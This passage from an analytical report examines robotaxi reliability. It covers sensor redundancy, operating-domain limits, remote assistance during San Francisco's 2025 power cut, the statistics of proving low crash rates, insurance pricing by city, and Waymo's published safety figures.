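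Musk's point about disagreement is reasonable. If a car brakes when either of two independent channels reports a hazard, its chance of missing a hazard is the product of the two channels' chances, but its false alarm rate is roughly the sum of their rates. Two channels that each give a false alarm every 1,000 miles together give one about every 500 miles, and braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end collision. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses almost twice as many real hazards as it would with one channel. Waymo avoids this choice by combining the data from all its sensors in one network, which can learn when to rely on each. Mobileye's multiplication does not apply here because the sensors do not feed independent channels.

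How far training can lower a camera-only car's failure rate depends on whether the car fails because its software misuses the images or because the images lack the necessary information. More training can correct the misuse, but it can't recover a pedestrian that glare or fog has removed from the image. Failures of this second kind set a floor on the failure rate, like the constant in a scaling law. Thirumalai likewise says that better AI can't fully compensate for inadequate sensing.

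Waymo's recalls are weak evidence for Tesla's approach of using cameras without lidar or radar. In the faults involving school buses, floods and hand signals, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly, so more sensors would not have helped. But faults like these are the ones to expect in a car that already has good sensors, because the lidar and radar may have prevented many other failures that never led to a recall. A fairer test would be to retrain the same software without lidar and radar, run both versions through the same difficult scenes, and count the dangerous mistakes. Until a developer publishes such counts, the case for extra sensors is strongest in darkness, glare and bad weather, where cameras most often lack the information the car needs.

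### What developers have spent

Public accounts give only a rough idea of the cost of this work. Google spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving project from 2009 to 2015, a figure that emerged in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. If Kelly's estimate of $25 billion to date is right, the project has spent about $24 billion since 2015, or roughly 15 times as much per year as before.

Much of the later money went to expenses such as vehicles, depots, staff and expansion into new cities, rather than to reliability. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of other young businesses, as "Other Bets", so outsiders can't separate these costs from spending on reliability.

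No public data series shows what each additional nine of reliability cost Waymo or any other developer. To produce one, a company would have to publish its yearly spending on reliability and its yearly rate of one kind of failure in one operating domain. Waymo's older public figures count disengagements and its recent ones count injury crashes, so they can't be used to work out how many nines the $24 billion bought.

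## Limiting where vehicles drive and helping them remotely

A developer can start carrying passengers long before its software can handle every situation. The developer can keep its cars away from the roads and weather they handle worst, program them to stop when their software has low confidence in what to do, and employ people to provide remote guidance.

### Leaving out the hard parts

Suppose a fleet drives 5% of its miles on a kind of road that causes half of the fleet's failures. If the company stops using those roads, the fleet's failure rate falls by 47% the same day. At a growth exponent of 0.5, the fleet's total mileage would have to grow 3.6-fold to achieve the same reduction through experience.

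Freeways were Waymo's best-known exclusion. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the company had been aiming for freeways since 2009 but began carrying passengers on them only in November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

Limiting where vehicles drive makes some trips slower and rules out others. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, Koopman said that airports were "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo could unlock, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*. A robotaxi can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the ride takes longer and competes less well with Uber.

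Weather exclusions are harder to plan around. A rule against driving in snow would not limit service in Phoenix, but it would occasionally shut down service across all of Denver at once, where Waymo also offers rides (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Some difficult situations will occur inside any operating domain. The vehicle usually responds by stopping, which is safe only in a suitable place. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4.

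### A request, step by step

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's letter to the senator gives the most detail about remote help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Signals between the car and the agent take about 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in the United States and 250 if the agent is in the Philippines. An answer usually arrives within seconds.

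The car continues to drive itself while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers. If advice arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data. In one example, the car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the path. After each request, the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

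The companies all say their software would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, disputes this, citing the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. Software can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it can't easily check a person's answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain.

### Advice and remote driving

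Delays matter much more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels 13 feet in that time.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose letter describes remote driving as part of its service. Its operators can take control as a last resort when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

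Remote driving also takes far more labour than remote assistance. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that simulated trucks needed 0.6 operators per truck to complete every trip with almost no delay. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

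Many of those 3,000 cars would have been parked or charging at any given time. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars were moving at once, or 23 per agent. Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

Cruise also disclosed that its cars made one request every four to five miles. All seven companies refused to give Markey their request rates. Waymo says only that its requests per mile have fallen materially, and that the raw number is not a useful measure because the car resolves most requests itself. Waymo could meet that objection by publishing the number of requests that agents answer. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions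 in 2022 to about 6%. That share could have fallen even if the total number of requests did not.

### When fewer requests are worth paying for

The cost of remote labour per vehicle-hour is

cost = *r* × (*m*/60) × *w* / *u*

where *r* is the number of requests per vehicle-hour, *m* is the minutes an agent spends on each, *w* is the hourly cost of an agent, and *u* is the share of paid time that agents spend on requests. Cruise's figures give a rough idea of *u*. Its cars were receiving assistance 2% to 4% of the time, so an agent responsible for 15 to 20 cars was busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

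In an illustrative case, each car makes 3 requests an hour, each request takes 0.6 minutes, and agents cost $30 an hour and are busy half the time. Remote labour then costs $1.80 per vehicle-hour, and one agent can support about 17 cars. A driver in every car at the same hourly rate would cost $30 per vehicle-hour, so remote assistance already saves 94% of the cost of drivers.

The table shows what further cuts in requests would save if each car works 4,000 hours a year and each tenfold cut costs $20 million in engineering. The cost is the same for each cut, following Karpathy's rule that each additional nine takes the same amount of work.

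| Tenfold cut in requests per vehicle-hour | Remote labour per vehicle-hour afterwards | Annual saving for 1,000 cars | Fleet needed to recover $20 million in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 0.3 | $0.18 | $6.5 million | 620 cars |
| From 0.3 to 0.03 | $0.018 | $650,000 | 6,200 cars |
| From 0.03 to 0.003 | $0.0018 | $65,000 | 62,000 cars |

Each cut saves a tenth as much as the one before, so the fleet must be ten times larger to justify it. If each cut also costs ten times as much as the last, the fleet must be a hundred times larger. Kelly's target of one person for 100,000 cars would require about 6,000 times fewer requests than in the first row, and savings on wages alone could hardly justify that.

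Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, made a similar point in 2023. According to Teslarati, he wrote that cars already needed assistance so rarely, 2% to 4% of the time, that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". He was probably right about wages, but a car waiting for help can also delay its passenger or block a street, and the formula doesn't account for many cars needing help at once.

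### The San Francisco power cut

Call centres often use the Erlang C formula to decide how many people to employ. It gives the chance that a caller has to wait, assuming that calls arrive independently. With the inputs above, 1,000 cars keep an average of 30 agents busy. About 5.5% of requests have to wait if 40 agents are on duty, and about one in a million if 60 are.

Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every car needs a new confirmation one minute after getting its last one. Sixty agents can answer 100 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every ten minutes and spends nine of those minutes waiting. Answering every car immediately would take about 375 agents.

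On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

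Just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Most eventually moved off by themselves, but people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

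Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggested several possible causes, including lost wireless connections, cars rejecting the advice they received, and a poor system for prioritizing requests. He noticed that some Waymos were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars before the rest could move. Waymo's explanation suggests that there were too many requests for the available staff. But *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted cellular networks, so lost connections may have contributed.

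Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service and was now changing them to suit a larger fleet. It began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the illustrative fleet, the same 60 agents could just about keep up if the cars asked for confirmation at only one dark signal in ten. But asking less often removes a check on the software, so the cars must be reliable enough at dark signals without it.

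Waymo also promised better emergency procedures, more training for the people who answer its hotline, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not give the ratio of agents to cars or say when the company would have more capacity.

An earthquake could be worse, because it might block roads and cut communications as well as power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, but hundreds of them would be looking at the same time.

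Hiring more agents can't fully solve this. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all American driving if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If every car on the road in Boston needed help at once, there would be 147,000 requests, or nearly eight for every operator in the country. Even the everyday estimate is optimistic, because the 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagements, and cars request advice much more often than test drivers take over. At 15 mph, Cruise's cars requested it roughly every 20 minutes.

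### Why expansion can raise the failure rate

Expanding the operating domain exposes vehicles to situations the developer had excluded. When Waymo expanded to freeways, Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, said "the edge cases are different" there. One of the company's engineering directors said that construction and police activity can also differ, and that collisions are more severe at higher speeds.

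The invented list of 1,440 fault types shows how large the effect can be. After 100 million miles, the fleet has 2.0 failures per million miles on its familiar roads. Suppose it enters a new domain with a list of the same size and shape, and 95% of the fault types at every level of rarity are the same as before. These familiar types contribute 1.9 failures per million miles. None of the other 5% have been fixed, so they contribute 5% of the original rate of 144 failures per million miles, or 7.2. The total is 9.1, more than four times the rate on the old roads.

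Most of this increase should disappear quickly, because engineers find the common new faults first. The rate would be about 3.1 after a million miles in the new domain and about 2.3 after 10 million. Rare faults take longer to find. For example, Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes a year after the company opened freeways to passengers.

A company that keeps expanding may therefore report a flat or rising failure rate while its software improves everywhere. In this invented example, the rates are failures per million miles.

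| Year | Share of miles in the new domain | Rate in the old domain | Rate in the new domain | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

The overall rate rises for two years, although both domains improve every year. When the mix of miles stops changing in year 4, the overall rate falls by almost half.

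An average can also hide a serious problem in a small new domain. When Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026, it said its cars safely passed through construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", as SFist reported. The first recall for driving into closed freeway lanes and ramps listed 13 events over 38 days. At 10,000 construction zones a day, that is about one event for every 29,000 zones. But most of those zones were probably on city streets. If one in a hundred was a closed freeway lane or ramp, the cars drove into about one in 290 of those closures.

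The human benchmark corrects for only part of this, because a closed lane or a dark traffic signal may be much harder for the software than for a person. A developer would have to publish failure rates and miles driven separately for its old and new domains to show whether the software itself is improving.

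## Why proving a low failure rate takes so many miles

Even if a developer published every crash and every mile, a crash-free record might only mean that its cars had not driven far. It takes many miles to distinguish a very reliable fleet from a lucky one, and the number of miles needed grows as the fleet becomes more reliable.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, and its developer wants to claim that the failure rate is below *F*. If the rate were exactly *F*, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−*Fn*), by the earlier formula for driving a given distance without a crash. The developer can claim 95% confidence once this chance has fallen to 5%:

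e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* ≈ 3/*F*

The fleet must therefore drive three times the mean distance between failures that it claims, without a single failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2025 rate of 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles.

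In this calculation, 95% confidence means that a fleet with a failure rate of *F* or worse would have such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below *F*.

The rule also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

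### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so a count of *x* deaths gives a rate accurate to within a fraction of about 1.96/√*x*, at 95% confidence. Setting this fraction to 0.2 gives 96 deaths, and a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

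A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to prove it with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 99, which is just enough of a difference to rule out luck at that confidence level. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

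| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The formula behind the last row needs correcting for large improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, it gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for more than 30 failures, and this fleet would be expected to have fewer than one in that distance. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. That is still about a twentieth of the distance needed for a 20% improvement, so it could take only a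 few years to prove that a much safer fleet is better.

Driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years with the assumed fleet of 100 test cars. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, objected to that assumption on a mailing list, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. A regulator certifying a new airliner type likewise has to judge whether that particular type will be safe, even though most past types have been.

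A fleet of 100,000 cars would quickly produce the evidence needed to prove a low failure rate, but it would expose the public to the risk that the evidence is supposed to rule out. Waymo has expanded in steps, so each stage of its service has provided evidence for the next.

### Ten times the miles for each nine

The required distance is 3/*F*, so cutting *F* tenfold multiplies the distance by ten. The table uses the human rates given earlier and a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

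| Rate to prove | Miles without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury-crash rate (1 per 265,000 miles) | 800,000 | 1.5 days |
| Human serious-injury crash rate (1 per 4.8 million miles) | 14 million | 26 days |
| National death rate (1 per 91 million miles) | 272 million | 1.4 years |
| A tenth of the national death rate | 2.7 billion | 14 years |
| A hundredth of the national death rate | 27 billion | 136 years |

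Suppose Karpathy is right that each nine takes a constant amount of work, and that some developer needs three years for each. Proving that the fleet matches the national death rate would take less time than the engineering. Proving the next nine would take more than four times as long as the engineering, and proving the one after that would take more than 40 times as long.

Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles to prove, but a growing fleet can keep the time per nine from increasing for a while. Waymo's total mileage grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. If a fleet's total keeps growing at that rate, it grows tenfold every 2.2 years, so each nine takes about 2.2 years to prove.

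The same rule applies to a single repair. If the hand-signal fault causes about one collision every 270 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 800 million miles, or four years, without another such collision before crash records alone could show that the repair had helped.

### What Waymo's miles establish

At the benchmark rate for human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over their 271.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's published rates imply that the cars had three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

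Errors in the data are unlikely to overturn this. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and leaves a crash out of the count if it can't get the report in time. If it had missed three crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%. It would have to have missed more than 40 for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

Outsiders can do this calculation only because Waymo publishes its mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. (IIHS is a research institute that insurers fund.)

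A low death rate is much harder to prove. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that the zero-failure rule requires for the national death rate, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 that killed one person. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes another fatal crash on 14 September, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then hit and killed the rider and drove away.

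Waymo's count of three includes both deaths and serious injuries, so at most three of those crashes were fatal, unless the count is missing police reports.

If failures occur, the 3 in 3/*F* becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A fleet with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of having so few failures over the resulting number of miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | Highest plausible rate after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
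|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

Based on two fatal crashes, the best estimate of Waymo's fatal crash rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the national figure to more than twice that figure. The comparison is also rough because the national figure counts deaths on all roads. A proper benchmark would count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo drives.

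Leaving out crashes that other people caused might seem fairer. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Among the crashes that involved the Waymo directly, the review found the fault mixed or unclear in only four. If Waymo's software has caused no deaths, the zero-failure rule applies again, and the software probably causes fewer than 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

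The benchmark would then also have to exclude human drivers who were not at fault, which would lower it. Fault is also hard to assign. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which another party makes contact with its vehicle, and nobody touched the Waymo in this one. Counting every crash with contact, regardless of fault, avoids arguments over blame but misses cases like this.

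The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Their death rate is probably lower too, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, but there have been too few deaths to confirm it.

### The 1993 arguments about software

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, so 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for 340 years.

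In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could establish very low failure rates for software by statistical testing. They wrote that reliability growth models did not avoid the need for enormous amounts of testing, and that running several separately written programs side by side did not avoid it either. Multiplying the programs' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, and showing this independence at such low rates would itself take too much testing.

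Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how much a test without failures should raise an assessor's confidence. As Strigini recounts, the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. He and Littlewood also doubted that the other evidence people used could justify such confidence.

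A simple case shows why testing adds so little. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, and the chance of a billion at about one in a million. Confidence that the system will run for a billion hours without failing has to come almost entirely from something other than the test.

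Safety targets are easier to prove for driving than for flying. Human driving results in about one death per 3.3 million hours, so the aviation target is roughly 300 times stricter than the human driving rate. A large robotaxi fleet can drive enough within a few years to be tested against that rate. A developer that claims its cars are several hundred times safer than human drivers faces the same difficulty as the aircraft designers in proving it.

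### Adding evidence from before the road test

Littlewood and Strigini's approach suggests one way to reduce the mileage. Developers don't put a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so an assessor could give them credit for simulation, design reviews and tests of individual components. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, do this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. (Strigini is one of the team.)

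Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Choosing a complete prior usually means making up details that nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit these beliefs.

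In one of the team's examples, a company aims to build cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. The target rate is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the claim to prove is that the rate is below *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the rate for human drivers.

If there are no deaths, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90% at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the odds in favour of the good car are

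(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the assessor starts only 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9), the required distance rises to 476 million miles. Starting at 50% confidence requires 273 million miles, almost the same as under the zero-failure rule.

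The saving therefore comes from the assessor's initial confidence, which may be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check these by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has yet shown how to justify strong enough initial confidence for the reliability people now want from driverless cars. A stopping system also works only if something detects the danger and triggers it.

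By the same formula, a single death raises the distance needed to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method also requires a lower limit on the failure rate, to allow for things like a sudden tyre failure, and the example uses 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. With one death, the least favourable prior puts the good car at this limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the car met its target.

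Much of that increase comes from the lower limit. Raising it to 10⁻¹¹ cuts the distance to about 710 million miles, but no amount of driving could show which limit is right. The method is therefore most useful for showing how much of a safety claim depends on belief and how much on driving. A regulator could ask the developer to state and defend its prior, and to say in advance how it would respond to a death.

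### Testing only the dangerous moments

Another reply is that testers learn little about a car's crash rate from most miles, such as those on an empty road. They could instead use importance sampling, which means creating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and then adjusting the estimated crash rate to reflect how often those situations really occur.

Suppose another driver cuts dangerously close in front of a self-driving car once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. Its true crash rate is then one per million miles. A simulator that makes the cut-ins a thousand times more frequent produces a crash about every 1,000 miles. The tester counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash, which gives the true rate of one per million miles. Observing 100 crashes takes about 100,000 simulated miles instead of 100 million.

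Deciding which vehicle should do what, and when, is harder in a street full of traffic. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the vehicles around the test car to choose dangerous manoeuvres, starting from records of how people drive. Ordinary moments would have swamped the training, so the team removed them and joined the critical moments together. They then tested a real car on closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

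At the upper end, the method cuts 275 million miles to 2,750. It would even make it feasible to demonstrate a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, since the required distance would fall from 27 billion miles to about 270,000.

The result can only be as accurate as the traffic model. If the model assumes that drivers cut in every 10,000 miles but they actually do so every 2,000, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be five times too low, however long the simulation runs. Extreme behaviour matters most and has the least data. For a related set of tests, Liu and colleagues, including Feng, used 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Their high-risk category covers cases that need harder braking than 99% of recorded drivers used, so about 117 recordings describe that range.

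As in training, a simulator can't reveal failures in situations it doesn't contain. Accelerated testing therefore measures the risk from known dangers well, but it is much less useful for estimating the remaining risk from rare, unknown ones.

Waymo has used a related approach to study deaths, reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This gives some evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for driverless cars to have them, but it covers only the kinds of crashes that human drivers have. Driverless cars could also cause new kinds, which would not appear in old police files.

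### What carries over after a software release

All of these calculations assume that the same car keeps driving in the same conditions, but developers change the software every few weeks. Strigini agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but finds it useful as a best case. If there are too few miles to support a claim even when all of them count, there are also too few when only some do.

Waymo combines all its releases in its safety figures, and notes that splitting them up would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. About 65% of the miles in those figures come from the year to June 2026. Waymo says it judges new releases by a separate safety process, not by these figures.

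Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks, during which the fleet drives 24 million miles without a serious-injury crash. On that evidence alone, the release's rate of such crashes is probably below 0.125 per million miles. That limit is below the human benchmark of 0.21, but 11 times Waymo's average. Six weeks without a death would show only that the death rate was less than about 11 times the national rate. To claim more, the company has to assume that the new release resembles the old ones.

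A long driving record usually still applies after a software update, but not always. It is good evidence about faults the new release inherits, but poor evidence about any it introduces. By mid-2025 Waymo's cars had driven 96 million driverless miles, but none of those miles were driven with the August release, which sometimes made the cars pass stopped school buses.

In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extended their method to such changes by treating the failure rates before and after as two separate unknowns. The assessor must state a belief about how the two are related, for example that the new roads are less demanding than the old ones. That belief determines how much the old miles count as evidence about the new failure rate.

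### What carries over to a new city

Insurers have to put a number on this, because they must set a price before a fleet has driven in a city. Their usual tool is credibility theory, which combines a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate, where *Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the distance driven in the city, and *Z* is the weight given to the city's own record. *K* is large when rates vary a lot within each city and small when they truly differ between cities.

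*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 Waymo crashes of every severity over an estimated 116 million miles, from June 2025 to April 2026.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
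| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record would get half the weight only after the fleet had driven that far there. This is surprisingly slow, since the 186 crashes in Los Angeles would normally be enough to estimate a crash rate quite well. *K* is so large because Jang measured large variation within each city across software versions and quarters.

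Some of that variation may not be real. Waymo publishes miles by city but not by software version, so a version may appear to crash more because it drove more. In a more detailed model, Jang found that the most common version had a crash rate about 14 times that of an older one, which is hard to believe.

The same model predicts crash rates for cities where it has no data. Its middle estimates are 0.68 per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, although the four cities with data average 5.59 and even Phoenix has 2.90. The predictions seem to leave out the effect of the most common software version, which multiplies the rate by about six in Jang's model. Including that effect would bring the predictions close to the observed average. An insurer that used the published figures would probably charge far too little.

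The ranges are wide. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold difference, so we can learn little about Miami from the model until cars have driven there.

Jang also tested whether knowing which cities have similar streets, populations and past crashes improves crash predictions. Jang predicted the crashes in each of four cities from data on the other three. Allowing cities to have different crash rates gave far better predictions than assuming one rate for all, but giving more weight to similar cities did not improve them further. Jang's simulations suggest that detecting a benefit from this weighting would take about twelve cities with 40 crashes each. At the average crash rate, it takes about 7 million miles in a city to reach 40 crashes.

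## Measured rates of improvement in driving and in aviation

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers without getting any safer from one year to the next. Showing improvement requires at least two failure rates, measured the same way at different times. Among driverless fleets, Waymo's crash totals come closest to providing them. Airline records go back half a century.

### Waymo's published series

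Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2023) made one of the first comparisons between purely driverless miles and a human benchmark. Their comparison covered 7.1 million miles in three cities. Waymo (2024) launched a public data hub and has updated it every few months since.

| Driverless miles | Data up to | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
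|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Oct 2023 | – | – | 80% | – | – |
| 22 million | June 2024 | – | – | 73% | 84% | – |
| 56.7 million | Jan 2025 | – | – | – | – | 85% |
| 96 million | June 2025 | – | – | – | 79% | 91% |
| 170.7 million | Dec 2025 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 3.90 | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220.6 million | Mar 2026 | 0.71 (0.60–0.83) | 3.91 | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

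The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals based on the number of crashes. The 22-million-mile figures come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* and cover only Phoenix and San Francisco. The figure for 56.7 million miles comes from Harvey (2025), *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and those for 96 million miles come from EVMagz.

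Waymo's injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark in all three 2026 releases, although its fleet drove another 100 million miles between the first and the last. Waymo presented this as a success because it had added airports and begun reporting on Atlanta in the meantime.

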